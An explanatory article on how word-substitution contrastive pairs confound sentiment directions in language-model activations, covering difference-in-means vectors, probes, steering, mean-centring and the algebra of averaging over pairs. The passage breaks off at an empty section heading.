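# Confounding in contrastive datasets: whether word substitutions isolate sentiment in the activations of language models

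## How a sentiment direction is found from pairs of texts

A sentiment direction is a direction in the space of a language model's activations along which text ranges from negative to positive. Researchers use such directions to tell from the model's activations whether a passage is favourable or unfavourable, and to push the model's writing towards praise or complaint.

Researchers usually look for a sentiment direction by starting with pairs of texts. A researcher writes "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible", runs the model on both, and compares the numbers the model computes as it processes them. Two texts that differ in one feature and match in everything else form a contrastive pair. An easy way to make one is to swap words in a fixed sentence, which is called word substitution. The method works only to the extent that the texts match in everything but sentiment, and "great"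 and "terrible" are also different words.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To generate text, it repeats this estimate, adding one token each time.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In current models, an activation often has more than 1,000 numbers, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Attention heads inside each layer carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so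 the activation at a word comes to reflect its context as well as the word itself.

In models of this kind, the activation at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The activations at "This", "movie" and "was" are therefore identical in the two movie sentences, and the first difference appears at the last word.

### Features as directions

An activation with 1,000 numbers is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes each feature of a text, such as its language or its sentiment, as a direction in that space. The idea is older than today's models: *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces it to regularities that Mikolov and colleagues reported in word vectors in 2013. A compact formula for it appears in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). Each concept $C_i$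 has its own vector $c_i$, and the activation $h$ is their sum:

$$h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

At the word "great" in the movie sentence, the sum might include a vector for positive sentiment, one for adjectives and one for films.

To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, one projects it onto that direction. If $\hat d$ is a vector of length 1, the projection is the dot product

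$$h \cdot \hat d = h_1 \hat d_1 + h_2 \hat d_2 + \dots$$

In an invented two-dimensional example with $\hat d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the activation $(3, 1)$ has a projection of $1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$, and the activation $(-2, -1)$ has a projection of $-2.0$. If $\hat d$ were the sentiment direction, the first would come from a positive text and the second from a negative one. Besides the right sign, the version of the hypothesis in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) requires the projection to rise or fall consistently with how strongly the property is present.

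*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a single activation typically has sizeable projections onto many directions. These directions need not be at right angles to one another. A model has to represent far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, and according to the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), it does so by letting directions overlap. If the direction for sentiment overlaps slightly with one for formality, a formal but neutral text will slightly shift the sentiment reading. This would happen even if the researcher had found exactly the right direction, and any flaw in the texts used to find it would add further error.

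*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* argues that a claim about a feature's direction is well defined only for a specific model, a specific location inside it, a definition of the feature and an evaluation dataset. The statement "GPT-2 has a sentiment direction" specifies only the model.

### The movie-review template

For sentiment, the method described here goes back to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), later revised as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024). The prompts in its main dataset all fill the two gaps in the same text: "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and the verb always agree in sentiment, so a prompt might contain "incredible" and "enjoyed", or "horrible" and "hated". A model that has picked up the sentiment should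 continue the positive prompt with a word like "great" and the negative one with a word like "terrible". The researchers wanted the simplest task they could think of that would bring out sentiment in very small models through next-token prediction, with no further training.

The pool contains 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. The researchers split the adjectives into 55 for finding the direction and 30 for testing it. The 2023 version includes the full lists.

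| Words | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives for finding the direction (55) | 31, among them *perfect*, *great*, *decent*, *adequate* | 24, among them *terrible*, *dull*, *tragic*, *inferior* |
| Adjectives for testing (30) | 16, among them *stunning*, *warm*, *modern*, *crisp* | 14, among them *vile*, *noisy*, *ancient*, *flat* |
| Verbs (8) | *enjoyed*, *loved*, *liked*, *appreciated*, *admired* | *hated*, *disliked*, *despised* |

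The lists of positive and negative adjectives differ in length, although Tigges and colleagues say elsewhere in the same paper that they trained on 30 of each. The discrepancy is small, but so is the amount of text used to find the direction, which comes from a few dozen adjectives placed in the same sentence about one subject.

The position at which activations are read matters a good deal. In the researchers' example prompt, the adjective is token 6 and the verb is token 9, counting from a start-of-text marker at position 0. Tigges and colleagues computed their directions from the residual stream at the adjective and kept the activations at the verb for testing. Because the model processes text from left to right, the activations at token 6 can depend only on the marker, the words "I thought this movie was" and the adjective, not on the verb. The opening words never vary, so every difference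 among these activations comes from the choice of adjective. The comparison at this position is therefore between two lists of adjectives in a fixed context, not between full positive and negative reviews.

The models came mainly from two families: GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI built for studies of this kind. They ranged from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The 2023 version used the smallest GPT-2 model for the movie-review continuations, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters for classifying real reviews, and the largest Pythia model for short stories with several characters. The 2024 version relies more on the largest Pythia model and repeats parts of the work on other small models, including Gemma and Qwen. All of these models are tiny by present standards, but the method does not depend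 on size.

### From activations to a direction

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Let $P$ be the set of positive prompts, $N$ the set of negative prompts, and $a^L_x$ the activation at the adjective of prompt $x$ in layer $L$. Then

$$v^L = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a^L_p \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} a^L_n$$

The vector $v^L$ is the average activation for the positive adjectives minus the average activation for the negative adjectives. Dividing $v^L$ by its length gives a direction, which is computed separately for each layer.

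The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. If activations are sums of concept vectors, the contributions of "movie" and of the past tense are the same in both groups and cancel. The result still contains sentiment, along with anything else that differs on average between the groups.

The formula uses only the average of each group, so the texts do not have to be paired. If every positive text has a negative partner, subtracting within each pair and then averaging gives the same result, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing is useful when writing the texts, because it helps keep the two groups alike in everything except the feature of interest.

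There is a sense in which this recipe is the best possible one. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, look for the single vector $v$ that, added to the activation $h_-$ of a negative text, lands closest on average to the activation $h_+$ of its positive partner. That means minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}(h_+ - h_-)$, the mean difference. The proof is correct, but it establishes only that the vector is optimal for turning these negative texts into these positive texts. If the positive texts are also more formal, the optimal vector adds formality too. Im and Li stress that the result depends on the quality of the dataset.

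The main alternative is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. The standard choice is logistic regression, which Tigges and colleagues write as

$$\mathrm{LR}(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot a}}$$

The output lies between 0 and 1 and can be treated as the probability that the text is positive. Training adjusts the weights $w$ until the output is close to 1 for the positive examples and close to 0 for the negative ones. The output exceeds one half exactly when $w \cdot a$ is above zero, so the probe also works by projecting $a$ onto a direction, which is $w$ divided by its length.

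The two methods can give different directions. The difference in means depends only on the two averages, while a probe also depends on how the activations scatter around them and may put a lot of weight on a difference that is small but very consistent. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the two directions nearly coincided on the movie-review adjectives, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 would mean the same direction. Tigges and colleagues took the general agreement between their methods as a sign that all of them approximate one underlying direction. They may be right, but all the methods used the same adjectives, so they would also agree if the positive and negative adjectives differed systematically in something besides sentiment.

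### Reading a label and steering

Once researchers have a direction, they can classify the sentiment of a new text by projecting its activation onto the direction and comparing the result with a threshold. Tigges and colleagues call the projection the "sentiment activation" of a token, and they colour passages by it, blue for positive and red for negative.

They can also write with it. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

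$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the opposite way. Tigges and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 model the opening of an enthusiastic film review. As they added increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction in the first layer, the continuations turned from praise to complaint.

Reading and steering are different uses, and a direction that suits one may suit the other badly. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, measured both for 500 concepts in two Gemma models. For detection they used a score that equals 1 when every text with the concept ranks above every text without it, and 0.5 when the ranking is random. The difference in means averaged 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940, which is no difference worth speaking of. For steering, another language model graded the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained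 the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Here the difference in means scored 0.239 and the probe only 0.098. (Simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, which puts both figures in perspective.)

Im and Li found the same ordering in a Llama chat model with about 7 billion parameters. They steered it towards seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or accepting correction, and tested it with multiple-choice questions. The mean difference worked better than a classifier's weights on all seven. For accepting correction, the model chose the target answer 90 per cent of the time with the mean difference and 82 per cent with the classifier's weights. Their theorem suggests that this is because the mean difference is the actual displacement from one group to the other, while a classifier only has to tell the groups apart. High accuracy in reading a label is weak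 evidence that a direction will control the output.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that almost all steering methods require contrastive samples, and *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes the mean difference as the most common choice of vector. Some work still uses plain word substitution. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) derives its emotion vector from pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", made by inserting 100 subjects into one template.

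Papers use different names for much the same arithmetic. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses "activation addition" for subtracting the activations of a single pair and "contrastive activation addition" for averaging over many pairs. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats both terms as other names for the difference in means.

*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) draws a more useful distinction between building the dataset, extracting a vector from it and applying that vector to the model. The comparisons between probes and mean differences concern extraction and application. Changing the method at either of these steps cannot correct a fault in the dataset, because every method starts from the same activations, which reflect every difference between the two groups of texts. Whether the result can be called a sentiment direction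 therefore depends on what else changes when "terrible" replaces "great".

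## What a word substitution changes besides sentiment

"Great" and "terrible" differ in spelling, frequency, emotional intensity and the words that tend to follow them. Any of these differences can affect a model's activations, and therefore the direction a researcher computes from them.

### The parts of an activation difference

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write the activation of text $i$ in a dataset as a sum:

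$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

The vector $f$ represents the behaviour that the whole dataset displays, and $\alpha_i$ is its strength in text $i$. The offset $b$ is the same for every text the model processes. The remainder $v_i$ covers everything about text $i$ that the rest of the dataset does not share.

The same formula can describe both texts of a contrastive pair, with a sentiment vector $s$ in place of $f$. Subtracting the negative text from the positive one removes the offset:

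$$x_i^+ - x_i^- = (\alpha_i^+ - \alpha_i^-)\,s + (v_i^+ - v_i^-)$$

Everything that the word swap changes besides sentiment is now in the second bracket. Jorgensen and colleagues assume that the remainders scatter independently around zero, which would make this bracket zero on average. That may be false for texts that someone has chosen for being positive or negative. If the positive texts tend to use commoner words, for example, the bracket has an average other than zero. Let $c$ be that average, $e_i$ the amount by which pair $i$ departs from it, and $\Delta\alpha_i$ the change in sentiment. The difference for pair $i$ is then

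$$d_i = \Delta\alpha_i\, s + c + e_i$$

The vector $c$ holds the shared confounds, which are unintended differences that point the same way in most pairs. The vector $e_i$ holds the differences specific to pair $i$. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the $e_i$ term but not $c$.

Whether a difference belongs to $c$ or to $e_i$ depends on the whole collection of pairs. *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer, 2011) gives "party" and "sunrise" the same positive rating, but "party" occurs 144.7 times per million words and "sunrise" 6.8 times. "Dead" and "distressed" have the same negative rating and occur 48.4 and 1.6 times per million. In the pair "party" and "distressed", the positive word is about 90 times as common as the negative one. In "sunrise" and "dead", it is about one-seventh as common. If every pair resembles "party" and "distressed",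 word frequency is a shared confound. If the dataset also has many pairs like "sunrise" and "dead", most of the frequency difference is pair-specific. A researcher with only one pair cannot separate $c$ from $e_i$, because there are no other pairs to average over.

A confound shared across pairs can dominate the result. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, warn that pairing cancels features common to both sides but may leave systematic differences in topic, style, formatting and length. They took ten concepts from AxBench, sorted the texts into five topic groups, and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90 per cent of the other came from a single group. Steering vectors from the skewed dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up about 72 per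 cent of their squared length. The steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic component from the vectors raised the score to 0.583, which shows that topic had caused the drop. The skew was deliberately extreme, and a difference in word frequency is probably much smaller than a difference in topic. Still, a user who did not know about the skew could not have detected it from the method itself.

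### What counts as a confound

A property of the texts confounds a sentiment direction if it differs on average between the positive and negative texts, affects the activations at the chosen layer and token, and could change without changing the sentiment.

A model that processes the same sentence twice computes the same activations, apart from rounding. Confounds specific to one pair of sentences look like random noise only because the choice of words was somewhat arbitrary. Running the model again on the same pairs does not reduce them, so a researcher has to write new pairs.

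It is harder to tell a confound from part of the meaning of "positive". Psychologists who study the emotional meaning of words traditionally use three scales: valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how intense an emotion it provokes) and dominance (how far it makes people feel in control). In *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013) collected ratings of lemmas (the dictionary forms of words) on all three scales from 1,827 people. Valence and dominance correlated at 0.717, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Words that make people happy usually also make them feel in control. Warriner and colleagues say this casts doubt on whether the scales measure independent things, and *Ousiometrics* (2021) finds the same overlap in a lexicon of about 20,000 words.

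A feeling of control can vary separately from pleasantness. In the lexicon that *Ousiometrics* maps, negative words range from "depressed" at the submissive end to "dictator" at the dominant end. If sentiment means pleasantness, dominance is therefore a confound, and a serious one given the size of the correlation. But a researcher who wants a direction for feeling good in a broad sense may be happy to include dominance. Researchers have to decide which meaning they intend before they build the dataset, because they cannot determine it from the activations.

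### How positive and negative words differ

The most basic change is to the token itself. "Great" and "terrible" enter the model as different vectors, which reflect what the model has learned about each word, including uses unrelated to sentiment, such as "great" meaning "large".

Words also differ in how many tokens they have. If one adjective is a single token and its partner is two, everything after the adjective shifts by one position, and the researcher has to decide which of the longer word's tokens to read. Tigges and colleagues avoided this where they could by swapping prompts of the same length and format, and by pairing phrases with equal numbers of tokens when they used real film reviews.

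Negative words are more likely than positive words to contain a negative prefix. The movie-review lists of Tigges and colleagues have "pleasant" and "adequate" on the positive side and "unpleasant" and "inadequate" on the negative side, and one of the three negative verbs is "disliked". The adjective pairs match closely in meaning, but the prefix changes along with the sentiment.

Frequency is the difference for which there is most evidence. Garcia and colleagues combined valence ratings for 1,034 English words with counts from a trillion tokens of web text. Positive words were more frequent, with a correlation of 0.222. The relation was stronger for self-information, defined as

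$$I(w) = -\log P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability that a word drawn at random from the text is $w$. Rare words have high self-information, and its correlation with valence was −0.368. Garcia and colleagues also calculated how unexpected each word is given its neighbours. "Violent", in their example, is less of a surprise after "dangerous murderers are" than after "fluffy bunnies are". Negative words were the less predictable ones on this measure too, although the correlation weakened to −0.254 when the calculation used sequences of four words. A language model learns by predicting tokens from their context, so it would be surprising if its activations carried no trace of how expected a word was.

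The table gives the main correlations with valence in English. The figures for self-information, predictability and length come from Garcia and colleagues, and the rest come from Warriner and colleagues.

| Property of the word | Correlation with valence | Number of words |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.717 | 13,915 |
| Age at which people learn it | −0.233 | 13,709 |
| Familiarity | 0.206 | 2,906 |
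| Arousal | −0.185 | 13,915 |
| Frequency (logarithm) | 0.182 | 13,763 |
| Ease of picturing it | 0.161 | 5,125 |
| Self-information | −0.368 | 1,034 |
| Unpredictability in four-word sequences | −0.254 | 1,034 |
| Length | −0.044 (not significant) | 1,034 |

Studies disagree about whether positive words are more frequent. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012), in *Positivity of the English Language*, rated more than 10,000 of the most common English words and found that they lean positive overall, but to much the same degree at every level of frequency. They collected their ratings on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, which Garcia and colleagues distrust unless researchers screen the participants. Poor ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because Warriner and colleagues also recruited there, discarded unreliable answers, and did find the correlation. Warriner and colleagues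 suggest that the earlier study covered too narrow a range, the top 5,000 words of each collection of texts, while their own covered nearly 14,000 words. In their data, valence rises by about two points on a nine-point scale from the rarest words to the most common. If they are right, frequency is less of a concern for a researcher who uses only very common words.

Except for dominance, these correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.182 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation, so it should not be hard to find positive and negative words of equal frequency. The correlations also describe the vocabulary at large, and the list of Warriner and colleagues is 63.5 per cent nouns and only 22.5 per cent adjectives. A set of 55 adjectives may show the same correlations, none, or the reverse. Researchers can use the ratings to decide which confounds to look for, but they still have to check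 the words in their own dataset.

### Unequal strength

Warriner and colleagues found a U-shaped relation between arousal and valence, with very positive and very negative words both more arousing than neutral ones. Among words rated above 6 for valence, arousal rises with valence (a correlation of 0.273), and among those rated below 4, it falls as valence rises (−0.293). If a dataset contrasts strong praise with equally strong complaint, arousal is roughly equal on the two sides.

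The movie-review adjectives vary in strength. "Fantastic" is among the most pleasant words in the whole collection of ratings, at 8.36 out of 9. "Dull", on the negative list, is among the least arousing, with the same arousal rating as "calm" (1.67, against an average of 4.21). A direction derived from "fantastic" and "dull" could partly represent the difference between boredom and excitement.

A remark by Tigges and colleagues makes it possible to work out the effect. Besides the sentiment direction, they found a direction for emotionally charged words of either kind. If $q$ stands for charge and $s$ for sentiment, a positive word contributes $q + s$ and a negative word $q - s$. Subtracting one from the other gives $2s$, and the charge disappears. Now let the positive word have strength $a$ and the negative word strength $b$:

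$$a(q + s) - b(q - s) = (a - b)\,q + (a + b)\,s$$

Emotional charge cancels only if $a = b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the difference is $0.5q + 1.5s$, so a quarter of the total weight is on charge. One mismatched pair matters little if another is mismatched in the opposite direction. If the positive word is stronger in every pair, charge becomes a shared confound.

Some published pairs differ in intensity as well as sentiment. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates its sentiment vector with the prompts "Write an enthusiastic review of a product you loved" and "Write a negative review of a product you disliked". "Enthusiastic" describes a strong emotion, whereas "negative" is a neutral term for an opinion, and "loved" is more extreme than "disliked". The natural opposites would have been "scathing" and "hated". The paper's formality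 pair is even less closely matched, contrasting a professional email about quarterly performance with a text message to a friend.

### The words that come next

The activation at a token also reflects what the model predicts will come next. After "This movie was great", for example, the model is more likely to predict praise. Representing positive sentiment arguably includes a general tendency towards praise, but it doesn't include a tendency to produce one particular word, such as "great" after "Conclusion: This movie is".

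There is a worked example of this confusion outside sentiment. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors for judging whether one statement entails another or contradicts it. The construction contrasts cases that the model gets right with cases that it gets wrong. When most of the errors fall in one class, the two groups also differ in their labels, and the vector approximates

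$$v \approx \mu_{\text{entailment}} - \mu_{\text{contradiction}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average activation for one label. Adding such a vector may simply push the model towards an answer, with no effect on its reasoning. Taking the main axis of variation instead of the mean difference led to the same failure, with accuracy on entailment down to 44.2 per cent. A sentiment vector from the last token of the movie-review prompt would be open to the same doubt, since every positive prompt there calls for a positive word. Reading the activations at the adjective, as Tigges and colleagues did, reduces this problem but leaves the differences between the adjectives themselves.

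### "Love" minus "Hate"

The simplest word substitution swaps one word for another with no sentence around it. In 2023, Turner and colleagues made GPT-2 XL write more lovingly by adding the activations for the word "Love" and subtracting those for "Hate". In their experience, the model kept its abilities better when they balanced an addition with a subtraction. ojorgensen tried to explain why in a LessWrong post, *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (2023).

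The explanation starts from the offset $b$, which the post calls the centre. The activations of a language model do not cluster around zero. Their average at a given layer is a large vector, and it is present whatever the text. So the activation for "Love" is the centre plus a vector for love, the activation for "Hate" is the centre plus a vector for hate, and

$$x_{\text{love}} - x_{\text{hate}} = (\text{love} + \text{centre}) - (\text{hate} + \text{centre}) = \text{love} - \text{hate}$$

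Subtracting the activations for "hate" from those for "love" removes the centre of the activations, which has nothing to do with love, but it also takes away hate. If love and hate are exact opposites on one axis, taking away hate is the same as adding more love. Otherwise, steering with the vector makes the text both more loving and less hateful, and someone who then measures a rise in positive sentiment cannot tell which of the two caused it. A vector computed from a single pair also includes every other difference between the two words.

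Jorgensen and colleagues later tested a vector for love that did not subtract hate. They averaged the model's activations on loving texts written by GPT-3.5 and subtracted only its general average. Given the first halves of toxic comments, GPT-2 Small wrote more positive and less toxic continuations with this vector than with "Love" minus "Hate". The comparison does not isolate the effect of the subtraction, since one vector came from a whole dataset and the other from two words. Another version of the experiment, which replaced the loving texts with comments that were merely not toxic, is more informative. It reduced toxicity without much increase in positive sentiment. "Loving" and "not hateful" are evidently different targets for a model, so a vector that combines them mixes two effects.

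### Fantasy, science fiction and sports

An experiment with stories in the same post by ojorgensen shows how much the centre matters. ojorgensen used ChatGPT to write short stories in three genres, including 200 fantasy stories of about eight lines, and averaged the activations for each genre at layer 29 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. To interpret the averages, the post lists the eight tokens in the model's vocabulary that score highest for each one. A reader couldn't tell from the lists which genre was sports, because the first seven tokens were the same for all three: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense", "fateful", "vast" and "larger".

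After subtracting the centre, the lists came apart. Fantasy gave "Elven", "warrior" and "enchantment", and science fiction gave "cosmic", "interstellar" and "asteroid". Sports was less convincing, with "swirling", "clenched" and "longing". These could be words from any dramatic story, which suggested that the sports vector still contained a general vector for stories:

$$x_{\text{sports}} = \text{sports} + \text{stories} + \text{centre}$$

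Subtracting the average activation over stories of different genres, instead of the centre, then changed the top tokens to "applause", "clinch", "cheering", "spectators" and "scoreboard", with "Wembley" a little further down. These tokens relate to sport in general, not just to stories about it.

It looks like a clean separation, but the general story vector has its own contents. Suppose the mixed collection contained fantasy, science fiction and sports in equal shares. Its average would then include a third of each genre vector, and the subtraction would leave

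$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{sports} - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{fantasy} - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{science fiction}$$

The result would steer toward sport and away from elves and asteroids, much as the vector for love steers away from hate. The post uses this effect deliberately in another example, where adding a fantasy-minus-sports vector to GPT-2 Small turned a story about a boy kicking a football into one about a magical creature at a lake.

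Lists of top tokens are weak evidence, and ojorgensen calls them anecdotal. When Jorgensen and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same model, layer and genres, subtracting the centre alone gave "victorious", "triumph" and "cheering" for sports, so the need for a further subtraction depends on details of the stories or of the average. There is better evidence that subtracting the centre matters. In six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, adding the average activation of worked examples to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, produced 29.2 per cent correct answers at layer 15, compared with 45.7 per cent when the centre was subtracted. The improvement did not appear at every layer.

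Subtracting the centre first makes no difference for pairs of positive and negative texts, because the centre cancels out in the difference between them. It matters when a researcher has only positive texts and must find something else to subtract.

### What the researcher subtracts

That choice can be written into the definition of the vector. In experiments on whether a model can report a concept that researchers have injected into its activations, the usual vector for a word comes from the prompt "Tell me about", followed by the word. The researchers take the activation just before the model's reply and subtract the average activation for a set of other words, for example 100 baseline words. If $C$ is this contrast set and $\bar a_C$ its average activation, the vector for the word $w$ is

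$$v_w^{C} = a_w - \bar a_C$$

For a second contrast set $D$, the two vectors differ by

$$v_w^{C} - v_w^{D} = \bar a_D - \bar a_C$$

Changing the contrast set shifts the vector of every word $w$ by the same amount, so all the vectors share this confound. If the baseline words are all nouns, the vectors for "great" and "terrible" both contain a component for being an adjective.

A larger contrast set makes the average more stable, so two large random samples from the same vocabulary will have nearly the same average. But samples from different populations, such as nouns and adjectives, will have different averages however large they are. Testing steering with several contrast sets would show whether its effect on a model's behaviour depends on the choice of set.

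With $s$ for sentiment and $q$ for emotional charge, positive minus negative gives $2s$, provided the words are equally strong. Positive minus neutral gives $q + s$, which contains as much emotional charge as sentiment. A researcher could call either one "the positive direction", but steering with the second might make a text more emotional rather than more favourable. The choice of baseline also matters for particular emotions. Xenos and colleagues measure each emotion relative to the average of all the emotion classes instead of a single neutral class, and they report that this change alone improves on the ordinary difference in means. One plausible reason is that the average contains what emotional texts have in common, so subtracting it leaves what is specific to joy or anger.

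### Whether any pair can differ in sentiment alone

No two English sentences given to a language model can differ only in sentiment, however carefully the words are chosen. If two sentences consist of the same tokens in the same order, their activations are identical. Changing the sentiment therefore requires changing at least one token or its position, which is already a difference besides sentiment.

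Imperfect pairs can still give a sentiment direction, as long as their differences other than sentiment do not all point the same way. In the formula for $d_i$, it is enough for $c$ to be close to zero, even if $e_i$ is not. For example, "party" can be more common than "distressed" if "sunrise" is rarer than "dead", because the two frequency differences point in opposite directions.

In small experiments, psychologists have long chosen words that vary in valence and matched them on arousal, frequency and length, as Warriner and colleagues describe. A sentiment researcher can use the word ratings to do the same, match the number of tokens as well, and report the average differences that remain between the two sides of the dataset. Matching covers only properties that someone has thought of and measured. Some ratings are also less reliable than others. When Warriner and colleagues compared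 ratings from two halves of their participants, the agreement was 0.914 for valence but only 0.689 for arousal, so two lists that match on rated arousal may still differ in the arousal that readers feel. Dominance will be the hardest to balance, because few pleasant words make people feel powerless.

Word substitution makes a sentence positive by putting a positive word into it, so the sentiment of the word and the sentiment of the sentence change together in every pair. This is true even when the two word lists match perfectly in frequency, arousal, dominance and length. But the two sentiments can differ, as in "not bad", which is mild praise that contains a negative word. If the activations carry a signal for the word alone, that signal belongs to $c$, and matching the lists won't remove it.

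## Why a large and varied dataset is expected to remove confounds

A researcher who cannot write a perfect pair can write many imperfect ones and average their differences. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) average the difference vectors over a whole dataset "to minimise confounding effects". Averaging reduces some confounds but does not help with others. Simple algebra shows which confounds it reduces.

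### The averaging argument

The argument assumes that every pair differs in the intended feature, always in the same direction, while the unintended differences vary from pair to pair. It also assumes that averaging shrinks the differences that vary and keeps those that stay the same. If these assumptions hold, the average difference over enough pairs contains only the feature.

The dataset that Mayne and colleagues used is a good example of the argument. They wanted a direction for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, and they had 340 multiple-choice questions about it. Each question appears once with "(A)" appended and once with "(B)", and the researchers read the activation at the letter, so each pair also contains an unwanted difference between letters. If "(A)" were always the corrigible answer, the vector would partly encode "A minus B", and adding questions would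 not remove this. In this dataset, the corrigible answer is randomly "(A)" or "(B)", so the letter difference points one way in about half the pairs and the other way in the rest. Averaging therefore shrinks it, even if the researchers don't know how the model represents letters. The average of 340 random signs typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{340}$, or 0.05, which leaves about a twentieth of the original letter difference.

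The third premise follows from arithmetic if the differences are independent. But a hundred pairs built from ten sentence frames provide only ten independent samples of the frames' effects.

The first premise can fail without anyone noticing. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used about 250 pairs for each of 17 concepts, including sentiment. In the original dataset for one concept, exfiltration (secretly moving data out of a system), about 72 per cent of the pairs had their labels reversed. Averaging those pairs gives a direction with the opposite sign and only 0.44 of the intended strength (0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44). Henry corrected the labels and extracted the direction again. For another concept, moral valence, the negative texts should have been morally neutral, but many were morally bad, and human raters accepted the pairs in only 45 per cent of their ratings. A probe still separated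 the two sides easily, so only the human ratings could reveal this problem.

The feature may also differ from one pair to the next. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes the difference in means on a safety dataset as a "broad, entangled mixture of disparate topics". The same could happen with sentiment. If "positive" means kindness in some pairs and good workmanship in others, the average difference contains both, in proportions that depend on the dataset.

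For sentiment, though, the second premise is the doubtful one. Some differences between positive and negative texts do not vary enough to cancel out, and the way a researcher collects the texts may keep others from varying. In the entailment example from *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, the model's errors fall almost entirely in one class, so collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the confound.

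### How close the average can come

The difference for pair $i$ was $d_i = \Delta\alpha_i\, s + c + e_i$, with a sentiment part, a shared confound and a part specific to the pair. From here on, let $n$ stand for the number of pairs, $s$ for the length of the average sentiment part, $b$ for the length of the shared confound $c$, and $\sigma$ for the typical length of $e_i$. (The letter $b$ is free because the offset it stood for has cancelled.)

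Suppose that the shared confound is at right angles to sentiment, and that the pair-specific parts are independent and average to zero. Their mean then has a typical length of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction, so all three parts are roughly perpendicular and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of their sum:

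$$\lVert \bar d \rVert^2 \approx s^2 + b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The part along the true sentiment direction has length $s$. The cosine between the mean difference and that direction is therefore

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + b^2 + \sigma^2/n}}$$

More pairs reduce only the last term under the root. As $n$ grows, the cosine rises towards $s/\sqrt{s^2+b^2}$ and stops there.

The table shows this calculation for invented values, $s = 2$ and $\sigma = 6$. In the middle column, the shared confound is $b = 1$, as it might be for pairs from a single template. In the last column, more varied pairs have reduced it to $b = 0.5$.

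| Number of pairs | Cosine, one template ($b = 1$) | Cosine, varied pairs ($b = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

A single pair is nearly useless in either case, because the pair-specific part is three times as long as the sentiment part. The first hundred pairs bring most of the improvement. With one template, making the dataset a hundred times larger after that raises the cosine by only 0.03. The cosine never exceeds 0.89, and at that value the confound makes up a fifth of the vector's squared length.

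A hundred varied pairs do better than 10,000 pairs from the template. Even 49 varied pairs are enough to do better than any number of template pairs, because $0.25 + 36/n$ is below 1 when $n$ exceeds 48.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of variety, because pairs that differ more from one another usually also have a larger $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ rises from 6 to 8, a hundred varied pairs give a cosine of 0.90, which is only just above the highest value the template can reach. Variety turns a shared confound into a pair-specific one, which still takes enough pairs to average away.

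### Size and variety

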